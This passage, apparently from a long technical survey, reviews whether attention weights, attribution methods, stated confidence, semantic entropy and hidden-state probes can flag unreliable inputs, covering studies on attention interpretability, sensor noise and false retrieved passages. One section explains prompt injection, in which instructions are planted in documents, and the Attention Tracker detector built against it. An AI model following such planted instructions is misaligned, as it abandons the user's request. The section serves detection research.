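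On film reviews, the average rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) of attention weights was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the effects of deleting words. On a task of separating hockey posts from baseball posts, no average exceeded 0.14. When a simpler network processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. Jain and Wallace suspect that each hidden state in a recurrent network contains information from many words, so the weight at one position doesn't apply to a single word.

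Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but other weights that emphasised "was" gave practically the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006. One exception was the task of recognising diabetes from hospital notes, where shuffling often changed positive predictions a lot, probably because a few words are enough to identify the disease.

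In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) deleted elements at the attention layer and rescaled the remaining weights. Deleting the element with the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than deleting a random one. But in 84 to 90 percent of cases in their main network, depending on the dataset, neither deletion changed the chosen class. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often carry the same clue, so any one of them is enough.

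Serrano and Smith also deleted elements in order of importance until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should require few deletions. Ranking by attention usually required fewer than a random order, but ranking by gradient often required fewer still. In 10 of the 16 networks whose elements contained information from neighbouring words, ranking by gradient required fewer deletions than ranking by attention for more than half of the test texts.

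Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so weights that someone inserts afterwards, separately for each text, may be ones the network could never produce. They proposed four tests:

- They fixed all weights at the same value. On two news datasets this barely lowered performance, so those datasets can't show whether attention explains anything.
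- They trained eight copies from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies anyway. It was stable on short film-review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes.
- They inserted the learned weights into a simpler network that processes each word on its own, to see whether the weights were useful there.
- They trained a complete second network to give the same predictions as the first with attention as different as possible.

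They found such second networks, although the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's version. The table shows the simpler network's F1 score with each set of weights.

| Weights in the simpler network | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.700 |

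The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter. On a task about types of anaemia, however, the weights from the network trained to differ worked equally well (0.932 against 0.931). These scores are also averages over a test set, whereas a doctor needs to know whether a particular answer depended on a particular source. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which describe how the network reached its answer. They agree that their results should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation. A warning about an unreliable input has to be faithful, so the two sides disagree less about using attention for such warnings than their papers' titles suggest.

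*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why one would use attention to get faithful importance scores when other methods, such as gradient-based ones, exist for that purpose. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes the debate as unlikely to end soon. The experiments in this debate changed the attention weights or deleted words instead of making the input less reliable, so they did not test whether importance scores can reveal unreliable inputs.

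### Do the weights fall when an input gets worse?

Wand, Vu and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Investigations on End-to-End Audiovisual Fusion*, trained networks to recognise 51 spoken words from sound and video of the speaker's mouth. They added the babble of other voices at three strengths. They measured saliency rather than attention. To do this, they took the absolute gradient of the correct word's score with respect to each input value, summed it over each source and averaged it over time. The table gives averages for speakers they had not used to choose the network design.

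| Training | Noise in the test | Audio saliency | Video saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each noise level | None | 1.82 | 3.92 |
| Separate network for each noise level | Strongest | 1.42 | 5.93 |
| One network for all noise levels | None | 1.87 | 5.37 |
| One network for all noise levels | Strongest | 2.05 | 6.27 |

Wand and colleagues conclude that the network adapts to the noise, and video saliency did rise significantly at every step. But the first two rows compare networks trained at different noise levels, so they show the effect of training. Only the last two rows show how one network responds to a change in its input. Audio saliency also rose between those rows, so an alarm for low audio saliency would have missed the noise. The ratio of video to audio saliency barely changed, from about 2.9 to 3.1.

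The combined network still recognised 90.3 percent of words under the strongest noise, compared with 78.2 percent from sound alone and 83.0 percent from video alone. A network can therefore use the better source even when its saliency does not identify the worse one.

Bao, Fountas and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Data Fusion based on the Global Workspace Theory*, measured attention directly. Their network estimates pain levels from body movements and electrical muscle activity. Each source has its own attention weights over both sources, and these weights change over time. With a little noise in the movement data, the share of cases in which that source's attention always stayed on itself fell from 51 to 31 percent. With noise in the muscle data, the corresponding share rose from 40 to 46 percent. In both cases, accuracy fell from 76.6 to 73.4 percent, which was not a statistically significant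 change. Bao and colleagues suggest that the muscle noise was too weak to matter, or that the network responds to the amount of lost information, since the movement data have 78 values per time step and the muscle data only four.

The most direct test of attention and sensor quality used simulated patients. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026), in *BioSync*, built a small network that separates healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment. It uses attention to combine heart rhythm, brain activity, wrist movement and speech, and has a second, linear path that bypasses the attention. They added bursts of artificial interference that covered up to half of a recording on average. The mean attention weights stayed between 0.21 and 0.31 (equal weights would be 0.25). Although one set of bursts damaged the heart and brain signals together, the correlation between the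 amount of damage and the attention weight was between −0.08 and +0.06.

In another test, the researchers replaced a whole source with random noise but measured only the AUROC of the diagnosis. The attention network first appeared more robust than logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. With four sources, that advantage disappeared once logistic regression was trained on 100 corrupted copies of the data instead of three. The advantage remained in a different simulated task with two sources, where the attention network's AUROC was 0.025 to 0.053 higher when at least 20 percent of patients had a corrupted source. The researchers did not establish why, so this result doesn't show that the advantage came from using attention to identify the noise.

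They also measured each source's contribution by removing it from undamaged data. In one simulation, the speech data contained no information about the diagnosis and removing them made almost no difference, yet speech received a weight of 0.25, the same as the other sources. When the network received a separate quality reading for each sensor, however, a learned gate followed reliability, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

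Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues explain this using the attention formula. Their network computes keys as linear functions of features that average zero, so noise makes a source's score more variable but doesn't consistently lower it. Suppose four sources all score 0, and noise raises one score by 2 half the time and lowers it by 2 the other half. That source's weight is then either 0.71 or 0.04, for an average of 0.38, compared with 0.25 without noise. The values also grow with the noise, so a noisy source can contribute more at the same weight.

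The network's weights are almost equal partly because of how the researchers trained it. Other training settings made the weights vary more between patients, but the AUROC did not improve and in one case fell from 0.874 to 0.769. The network has only about 1,100 parameters, and larger networks with real data may behave differently.

Even if an input's weight falls, the reason may be that the input is irrelevant. A reliable ECG may add little when an X-ray already shows an enlarged heart, and a web page about another subject may get a low weight although every sentence on it is true. Engineers can compare clean and damaged copies of the same input in an experiment, but in use they have only one copy, and its low weight could mean that it is either unreliable or irrelevant.

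### Attention that moves towards the bad input

For hostile text, the warning sign can be a rise in attention. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in a document, hoping that a language model will follow it instead of the user's request. In *Attention Tracker* (2024), Hung and colleagues examine the last token before the model starts its answer. They add up the attention weights from this token to the user's instruction:

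score = Σ_{i in the user's instruction} α_i.

Hung and colleagues measure attention to the user's instruction separately for each attention head, one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in every layer. Under attack, attention in some heads moved from the user's instruction to the planted one, which they call the distraction effect. They identify the heads that show this effect once, using artificial examples. Their detector then raises an alarm when these heads' attention to the user's instruction falls below a threshold. It needs only one run of the model, but it requires access to the model's internal weights.

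The method is better than a general search for low attention because it measures whether attention has shifted away from one known piece of text. It also comes closer to measuring dependence than a detector of suspicious wording does, since Hung and colleagues link the shift to successful attacks. But this correlation doesn't establish that the shift causes the attacks to succeed. To test that, researchers would have to change the attention in these heads and see whether the model's answer changes.

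*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the original AUROC scores as strong but notes that they come from single exchanges. It aims to test the detector on agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, and to check whether the chosen heads and threshold still work on new data. It also proposes replacing the threshold with a trained linear classifier, which would make the method less simple because it needs labelled examples.

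The distraction effect concerns competing instructions. A document that gives a false date contains no instruction, so there is little reason to expect the same shift. The model may give the sentence with the date a high weight whether the date is true or false, because that sentence answers the question.

### Attributing the uncertainty to parts of the input

An attribution method divides responsibility for one of the network's output numbers among the parts of the input. That number is usually the probability of an answer. It can also be the entropy of the prediction, in which case the aim is to find which source makes the network uncertain.

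The cheapest way is to take the gradient of the entropy. For a network with two possible answers, a probability p and an entropy H in bits, the chain rule gives

∂H/∂x_i = log₂((1 − p)/p) × ∂p/∂x_i.

The first factor is the same for every input value x_i, so ranking the input values by the size of this gradient gives the same order as ranking them by their effect on the probability. At p = 0.5, where the network is most uncertain, the factor is zero and the method attributes none of the uncertainty to any input value. The two rankings can differ when there are more than two possible answers, or when the method uses the disagreement between several networks instead of the total entropy.

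Shapley values avoid the problem at p = 0.5 because they use whole sources instead of tiny changes. They come from a rule in game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Engineers add the sources one at a time, record how much each changes the entropy, and average over all possible orders. For two sources, the ECG's share is

½ [H(ECG) − H(none)] + ½ [H(both) − H(X-ray)].

A positive share means the source made the network less certain. The shares of all sources add up to the total change in entropy.

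In the example from the previous section, the X-ray alone gives a probability of 0.9 for an enlarged heart, and a sound ECG with a pattern six times as common in normal hearts as in enlarged ones lowers it to 0.6. Suppose the probability without either source is 0.5. The table compares this ECG with two that contain only noise.

| ECG | Probability with ECG alone | Probability with both | X-ray's share | ECG's share |
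|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, evidence against an enlarged heart | 0.14 | 0.60 | −0.08 | +0.05 |
| Noise that has no effect on the network | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0 |
| Noise that acts as sixfold evidence for an enlarged heart | 0.86 | 0.98 | −0.50 | −0.37 |

Only the sound ECG receives a positive share, because it correctly contradicts the X-ray. The noise in the last row does the most harm but appears to reduce uncertainty. If the noise had acted as evidence against an enlarged heart, its share would have been +0.05, the same as the sound ECG's. A positive share can therefore alert the doctor to a conflict between sources, but it can't show which one is unreliable.

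The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of parts. Three sources have eight combinations and twenty have more than a million, so for pixels or words engineers have to sample the combinations. They must also choose what replaces a missing part, such as an average value or the corresponding part of another example, and this choice can change the shares.

CLUE, short for *counterfactual latent uncertainty explanations*, looks for a similar input on which the network would be more certain. It needs a second, generative network that turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic input G(z). Engineers first find the z that best reproduces the original input x. They then adjust z in small steps to reduce

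H(G(z)) + λ × distance(G(z), x),

where H is the entropy of the original network's prediction and λ controls how far the new input may move. Finally, they compare the new input with x. If the main difference is that a noisy stretch of the ECG has become smooth, the noise probably contributed to the uncertainty.

The generative network is meant to stop the search from lowering the entropy through tiny, meaningless changes of the kind an attacker might use. But the result depends on what that network has learned to produce. If its training data contained no loose electrodes, it may be unable to reproduce the noisy trace even before the search begins. The search can also make a borderline case certain in either direction, and the nearest certain input may lead to the wrong diagnosis. If a false or noisy input has already made the diagnostic network confident, CLUE has little entropy to reduce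 and therefore nothing to explain.

### Checking an attribution by deletion

A deletion test checks whether the parts with the highest attribution cause the uncertainty. Engineers rank the parts, remove the top one, run the network again, record the entropy and repeat. If the ranking is good, the entropy should fall faster than when parts are removed at random. The comparison should also include a ranking based on the ordinary answer, since attributing the uncertainty is useful only if it reveals something that this ranking doesn't. Serrano and Smith follow the same pattern of repeated deletion but record when the chosen class changes.

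Removing parts of an input can produce one unlike any in the training data, and a network can be unreasonably confident on such inputs. The entropy may then fall simply because something is missing. For a related reason, Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining attention weights so that later layers would not receive smaller values than they did in training.

Using entropy as the measure of success has a more basic problem. In the first row of the table, deleting the sound ECG lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.47 bits, so the attribution would pass the test even though the deletion removed valid evidence. To test whether attribution finds unreliable inputs, engineers therefore need to damage a known source and check whether the attribution ranks it first. They should also check whether the network makes fewer errors without that source.

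Removing a source and measuring the resulting errors is also an uncertain way to judge how informative that source is. In the BioSync simulations, the researchers knew how informative each source was and compared this with the loss of AUROC after removing it. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.10 to +0.85 across six scenarios with 360 simulated patients each. Sources can overlap, so removing an informative one may lower AUROC only slightly.

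## Language models' confidence when their documents are wrong

Language models often answer from documents that a search system supplies (retrieval-augmented generation). The documents can supply facts that were missing from the model's training, but they may also be irrelevant, or fluent but false. The attribution methods in the previous section need the network's gradients or many runs on altered inputs. Most users of a commercial model can only send text and read the reply, so researchers have looked for signs in the output itself that a document is unreliable.

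### Token probability, stated confidence and agreement

Suppose a user asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The correct answer is 1932, but one retrieved passage gives 1934.

The model produces its answer one token at a time and assigns each token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of only 0.35. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, describe the usual correction, which averages the logarithms over the T tokens of the answer:

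exp( (1/T) Σ_t ln p(token t | input, earlier tokens) ).

For the ten-token answer, this gives 0.9. The input includes the retrieved passages, so a passage with the wrong year makes "1934" a very probable token. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add that token probabilities mix evidence from the passages with what the model learned in training, so they can't show how much comes from each.

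A user can also ask the model for a percentage, and the wording of the request varies widely. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a prompt that shows the model a question and its own earlier answer, then asks it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a range of ten percentage points. Users can get this stated confidence without access to the model's probabilities, but ordinary training does not tie it to how often the model is right.

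The third signal is agreement. Engineers ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and group the answers by meaning, so that "1932" and "It opened in 1932" count as one. If a share s_c of the answers falls in group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ_c s_c log₂ s_c.

A simpler version uses only the share of the largest group. The table gives invented results for ten answers to the question about the bridge.

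| Supplied text | Answers | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Six 1932, two 1930, two 1934 | 1.37 |
| Correct passage | Ten 1932 | 0 |
| False passage | Ten 1934 | 0 |
| Both passages | Five 1932, five 1934 | 1.00 |

If a passage gives a false year and all ten sampled answers repeat it, their entropy is zero, just as it would be if the year were true. Sampling randomly varies the choice of words, but every answer is based on the same passage, so drawing more answers can't reveal an error that the passage causes each time.

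Agreement can still be useful when the passages conflict, as in the last row. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared it with stated confidence on a mixture of helpful and unhelpful passages. For three of their four models, the share of matching answers was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.17 to 0.34 compared with 0.41 to 0.44 for a stated percentage. For the fourth, the stated percentage was better calibrated. On yes-or-no questions, however, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance (an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55). Their groups of contradictory passages also include the correct passage, which can make the sampled answers differ in a way that a single false passage would not.

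### What contradictory and irrelevant passages do to stated confidence

The paper on NOVA, a training method, begins by measuring how well existing models state their confidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, and two models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from Natural Questions, which contains real search queries; HotpotQA and Bamboogle, which require combining several facts; and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions. For each question, the models received three Wikipedia passages and gave an answer with a confidence between 0 and 100 percent.

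Averaged over the four collections, every model's ECE was above 0.4 with both search methods, and one model's reached 0.58. The ECE was much lower on StrategyQA (0.17 to 0.27) than on Bamboogle (0.57 to 0.76). No model's average fell below 0.4, whether the prompt was plain, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or asked for a confidence at each step.

Ordinary search results contain many kinds of fault at once, so Liu, Wang and colleagues then controlled which kinds of passage each model received. They gave each model the correct passage, either alone or with two others written by another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The added passages were irrelevant, related to the question but insufficient to answer it, or contradictory (supporting a wrong answer). The table averages the results over the four question collections and the three possible positions of the correct passage.

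| Passages | Llama, ECE | Llama, AUROC | DeepSeek-Llama, ECE | DeepSeek-Llama, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passage alone | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| With two irrelevant ones | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| With two related ones | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| With two contradictory ones | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

When models are given contradictory passages, their stated confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues plotted average confidence for two collections, and in both it stayed at about the level it had with the correct passage alone. The expected calibration error (ECE) therefore rose because the models made more errors while stating about the same confidence. An engineer who monitored only average confidence would not have noticed the additional errors.

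Irrelevant and related passages had a smaller effect on calibration, but they raised average confidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that the models become more confident simply because they have more text. An irrelevant passage provides no evidence about the answer, so it should not raise confidence.

Llama's AUROC also varied with the order of the passages. It was 0.60 when the correct passage came last, after the two contradictory ones, and 0.43 when it came first. Contradictory passages always outnumbered the correct one two to one, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to one false passage among several true ones, which may be more common in practice.

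Llama did worst when all the passages supported wrong answers. Its ECE was 0.78 and its AUROC 0.42, so it tended to state slightly more confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. With only irrelevant passages, the AUROC was 0.74, higher than with the correct passage alone. A model's stated confidence can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones reasonably well when evidence is missing, even if it fails to do so when the evidence is false.

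All these figures are somewhat uncertain because an answer counted as right if it contained the correct answer anywhere, so a reply that mentioned both 1932 and 1934 would have passed. The false passages were also artificial, and real errors on web pages may be easier or harder to recognise.

### Training a model to judge its passages

Liu, Wang and colleagues wrote three rules to correct the overconfidence. If passages contradict each other or the model's own knowledge, the model should answer from memory, with the confidence it would have had without any passages. It should ignore irrelevant passages, and if no passage helps, it should also answer from memory.

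They then had each model produce its own training examples. For questions from HotpotQA, they assembled groups of three passages that were contradictory, consistent or useless. Each model produced 16 responses per question, in which it judged every passage and the group as a whole, applied the rules, and gave an answer with a confidence. For Llama, this produced 96,000 responses, which they filtered as follows:

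- They removed responses in an unusable format, which left 78,200.
- They removed those that misjudged the passages, which left 35,255.
- They removed those that did not explicitly apply the rules, which left 28,790.
- For each question, they kept the response with the lowest Brier score, which left 4,895.

Keeping only the questions that remained for all four models and balancing the kinds of passages left 1,945 examples per model, which were used for further training.

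Training lowered the average ECE by 10.9 percentage points compared with a plain prompt. For Llama, the ECE fell from 0.41 to 0.27 and the AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.75. For DeepSeek-Llama, the ECE fell from 0.41 to 0.31, but the AUROC rose only from 0.66 to 0.68. The average drop in ECE was larger with real search results, at 14.6 points with one search method and 19.1 with the other. The trained models were still far from calibrated on those results, with average ECEs between 0.19 and 0.42.

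Putting the rules in the prompt, without any training, reduced ECE by about half as much as the full method. But it lowered AUROC for three of the four models, so it mostly made them less confident rather than better at recognising their errors. Training on the same answers and confidences without the reasoning also did worse than the full method, and two models were worse calibrated than with the plain prompt. The written judgments about the passages therefore seem to help.

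For example, Llama was asked to name the home planet of a character in *The Simpsons* using three passages, one with the correct planet and two with different wrong ones. Before training, it gave a wrong planet with 80 percent confidence. After training, its confidence fell to 10 percent, and its explanation cited the disagreement among the passages and the rule about contradictions.

### Is memory a good fallback?

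The rule about contradictions assumes that a model's memory is a better basis for an answer than conflicting passages. Liu, Wang and colleagues also measured ECE without any passages, which allows a rough check of this assumption. The table compares those results with the ECE for a correct passage and two contradictory ones, all measured before the new training.

| Questions | Llama, contradictory passages | Llama, no passages | DeepSeek-Llama, contradictory passages | DeepSeek-Llama, no passages |
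|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Natural Questions | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Bamboogle | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

Falling back on memory would improve calibration on StrategyQA and worsen it on the other three collections, although Llama's difference on Natural Questions is within the margin of error. The comparison is not exact, because the models received different prompts with and without passages, but the differences on Bamboogle are much too large to ignore. When a model has little information about a subject, its answers from memory are both wrong and confident.

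The rule makes more sense when every passage is false. Llama's average ECE was 0.78 with only false passages and 0.54 with no passages. But if the false passages agree with each other, the model would have to detect a conflict between them and its own stored knowledge. The contradictory groups in the training data always included the correct passage, so they did little to train this ability.

Liu, Wang and colleagues defend the rule as a cautious way to state confidence, not as the best way to find the right answer. They accept that one of the contradictory passages may be correct and that the model's memory may be out of date. They also write that the fallback does not hurt accuracy. This is true for three of the models, whose accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points, but accuracy fell by about five points for Llama, which also had the largest improvement in calibration.

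It is also unclear whether the trained models follow the rule. The filter that checked whether responses applied the rules searched for words such as "rules" and "Step 4", but did not compare the answer with the one the model gives from memory. The models may therefore have improved by recognising a contradiction and lowering their stated confidence, as in the *Simpsons* example, which they can do without answering from memory.

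### The same question with a misleading text

Stated confidence might fail only because models are bad at putting their uncertainty into words. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, looked instead at the logits behind each token. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions and had GPT-4.1 mini write misleading texts for them. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times each with no text, with a correct text and with a misleading one. GPT-4.1 mini also graded the answers.

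The share of right answers was close to 1 for most questions with correct texts and close to 0 for most questions with misleading texts. The models therefore gave wrong answers consistently when the texts were misleading, and agreement between samples fails as an uncertainty signal in this situation.

To measure uncertainty, Zhou, Medina and Chawla applied the evidential networks' formula u = K / S to each token. They used the K largest logits as the evidence, so S is the sum of these logits plus K. They averaged the lowest values of u in each answer and looked at questions that a model mostly got right without a text but mostly wrong with a misleading one. A useful uncertainty signal should rise when the misleading text is added. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 it fell, and in Fanar, a model specialised in Arabic, it varied less from question to question and fell only slightly. gpt-oss-20B was a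 partial exception because its uncertainty stayed fairly stable, but this still gives no warning that the answers have become wrong.

The way u is calculated limits this result. It depends on the absolute size of the logits, while the softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between them. For two logits of 20 and 10, u is 0.063. Adding 10 to both lowers u to 0.038 without changing the probabilities. Ordinary language models are not trained as evidential networks, so a change in u may partly reflect such shifts.

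The other limitation is that the prompts with and without a text gave different instructions. When the models received a text, the prompt told them to answer only from the supplied sources and to say if these did not contain enough information. The prompt without a text had no such instruction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the false text from the effect of being told to rely on it. A model that repeats a false claim under this instruction is doing what the user asked, and it may have good reason to be certain about what the source contains. However, many real systems use similar instructions, and low uncertainty would be equally misleading there.

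Zhou, Medina and Chawla also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer was right. The table compares the AUROC of the average token log-probability with that of a classifier trained on the hidden state of the answer's last token.

| Model | Signal | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar | Token probability | 0.597 | 0.774 | 0.757 |
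| Fanar | Hidden state | 0.706 | 0.739 | 0.790 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Token probability | 0.591 | 0.774 | 0.635 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Hidden state | 0.794 | 0.812 | 0.703 |
| Gemma 3 | Token probability | 0.545 | 0.806 | 0.683 |
| Gemma 3 | Hidden state | 0.728 | 0.810 | 0.834 |

The classifier was clearly better on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, but barely better or worse on the trivia questions. Averaging the hidden states of several tokens sometimes improved the results further, although the researchers report only the best of the combinations they tried. They designed this part for models that answer from memory and do not describe testing it with misleading texts. The classifier may therefore detect gaps in a model's knowledge without detecting false documents. Probes trained on correct and incorrect context can test this distinction directly.

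### Rewarding accurate percentages

Instead of reading a better signal from an existing model, engineers can train the model to state one. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training makes those with higher rewards more probable. If the model states a confidence p, its reward is

2p − p² for a right answer, and −p² for a wrong one.

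This is 1 minus the squared error of the confidence for a right answer, and 0 minus the squared error for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is

2qp − p² = q² − (p − q)².

As with the Brier score, the best choice is p = q. The remaining term, q², grows with the chance of being right, so the model also gains by finding better answers. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns nothing, whereas a plain Brier score would reward it as highly as a right answer given with full confidence.

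Guo, Gu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on 500 questions from each of five collections.

| Questions | Accuracy after training | ECE before | ECE after | Average confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28% | 0.407 | 0.164 | 44% |
| HotpotQA | 36% | 0.459 | 0.085 | 38% |
| MuSiQue | 14% | 0.543 | 0.089 | 23% |
| Natural Questions | 48% | 0.367 | 0.033 | 50% |
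| TriviaQA | 68% | 0.242 | 0.211 | 48% |

The last column follows from the separate averages for right and wrong answers. It shows why the ECE barely improved on TriviaQA. The model was overconfident before training and about 20 points underconfident afterwards. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it was still about 16 points overconfident after training. If engineers pooled the two datasets, the underconfidence and overconfidence would largely cancel.

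Training reduced the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 from 89 percent to 4 percent. On a combined test, it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.357 to 0.036, whereas temperature scaling only reduced it to 0.185. Ordinary supervised training on confidence labels left the ECE above 0.2 and lowered the share of exactly correct answers.

In a second version, Guo, Gu and colleagues trained the model to insert a marker into its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it, and −2 for a wrong answer without it. Their figures imply that the marker appeared in about 82 percent of wrong answers after training, up from 46 percent, but also in 36 percent of right answers, up from 3 percent.

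Guo, Gu and colleagues used low confidence to trigger a search for documents. The trained model searched on 48 percent of questions and gave exactly the right answer to 42 percent, compared with 28 percent for an untrained model that always searched. Always searching lowered the untrained model's share of exact answers from 29 to 25 percent on Natural Questions and from 55 to 43 percent on TriviaQA. Real search results can therefore reduce accuracy even when nobody has planted a false document.

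The training covered questions without supplied documents, and the paper describes no test with deliberately false documents. The same reward could be used with false documents in the training data, but the model would learn to identify them only if they differed detectably from true ones. Suppose 10 percent of the documents are false, the model always repeats them, and they are indistinguishable from the true ones. The model would then maximize its expected reward by giving every answer a confidence of 0.9. It would be perfectly calibrated on that mixture, with an AUROC of 0.5. If an attacker raised the share of false documents to 50 percent, the model would be overconfident by 40 percentage points.

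### Results on the frontier models of 2026

All the models in these experiments are small compared with current commercial systems. Larger models may know more and notice more contradictions, but recent tests do not suggest that their stated confidence is dependable in general.

The study closest to a retrieval test is *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which compares answers from clean evidence with answers from evidence buried in other material. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 percent or more for nearly every answer. Among those answers, its average confidence was 98.5 percent with clean evidence and 98.4 percent with buried evidence, while its accuracy was 83 percent and 81 percent, respectively. Burying the evidence made it harder to find but did not make it false, so we can infer little about contradictory documents from the small drop in accuracy.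 But it is hard to set a useful threshold on a signal that takes almost the same value for every answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 varied its stated confidence more.

Models also differ in whether they overstate or understate their confidence. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), language models had to name the author of a text. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right in 5 percent of cases but stated an average confidence of 43 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol was much closer, with 11 percent accuracy and 14 percent confidence, and the Claude models stated confidence below their accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with at least 80 percent confidence in 0.4 percent of its answers, compared with 3.3 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. A confidence threshold that works for one model can therefore fail for another.

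When the input contains a misleading cue, a model's confidence may not even be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging an author's age from written answers, and several mistook an informal or formal style for a sign of age. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. The models that most often made this mistake stated confidences of 73 to 88 percent. Where confidence is higher for wrong answers, sending low-confidence answers to a person for review would pick out the better answers and let the worse ones through. The study covers a single task and includes the older GPT-4o.

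## Reading reliability from hidden states

A language model's hidden states may differ between true and false passages even when it can answer with equal confidence about both. Zhou, Medina and Chawla found that a classifier trained on hidden states could detect wrong answers better than token probability, but only for some kinds of question. These methods require access to the model's internal calculations, so only users of open models and the companies that run closed ones can use them.

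### How to build a linear probe

Suppose engineers want a probe that predicts whether a model's answers are right. They usually proceed as follows:

1. They collect questions with known answers, have the model answer them, and label each answer right or wrong.
2. For each question, they record the hidden state h at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the question.
3. They fit a logistic regression to part of the data.
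4. They repeat this for other layers and keep the layer with the highest AUROC on a second part of the data.
5. They measure the AUROC of the chosen probe on a third part, which they have not used before.

The logistic regression has the form

P(answer is right | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where w contains one weight for each number in the hidden state and b is a constant. Fitting looks for the w and b that give the best log score, with a penalty for large weights. Suppose h had only two numbers, w were (2, −1) and b were −0.5. A hidden state of (1.0, 0.5) would give a probability of 0.73, and one of (0.2, 1.1) a probability of 0.23.

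The penalty is needed because a hidden state in a model with 7 billion parameters has about 4,000 numbers. With fewer training examples than that, some set of weights can almost always separate them perfectly, even if the labels are random.

Choosing the layer on separate data prevents a similar error. If a probe is useless at every layer and the test set has 200 right and 200 wrong answers, each layer's AUROC varies by about 0.03 by chance. The best of 32 independent layers would score about 0.56. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it always inflates the probe's score.

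The choice of token determines when the signal is available. A system that reads the hidden state at the last token of the question can still search for documents or decline to answer before the model has written anything. The hidden state at the last token of the answer comes later, but it also reflects what the model wrote.

The training labels determine what a probe learns to detect. If they mark answers as right or wrong, the probe learns to predict errors. To detect false passages, engineers would have to label the passages instead, and to detect dependence, they would need labels from a removal test.

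### The logit lens

A probe needs labels, but engineers can also read intermediate layers with a tool the model already has. At the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W_U to get a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state h_ℓ of an earlier layer ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U h_ℓ).

The result is the set of token probabilities the model would output if it stopped at that layer. Suppose a passage says the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1934, and the model repeats that year. The table shows invented results in which each year is one token.

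| Layer | 1932 | 1934 | 1930 | Entropy (bits) | Rank of 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.51 | 2 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Last | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1 |

The output looks certain, but the correct year ranked highest at layer 15. If real models behaved like this, their intermediate layers would reveal a conflict between the passage and the model's memory.

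Intermediate layers may represent information differently from the last layer, so the logit lens can give misleading probabilities. The tuned lens is meant to correct this by applying a learned linear adjustment to each layer's hidden state before W_U.

### Predicting right answers from the layers

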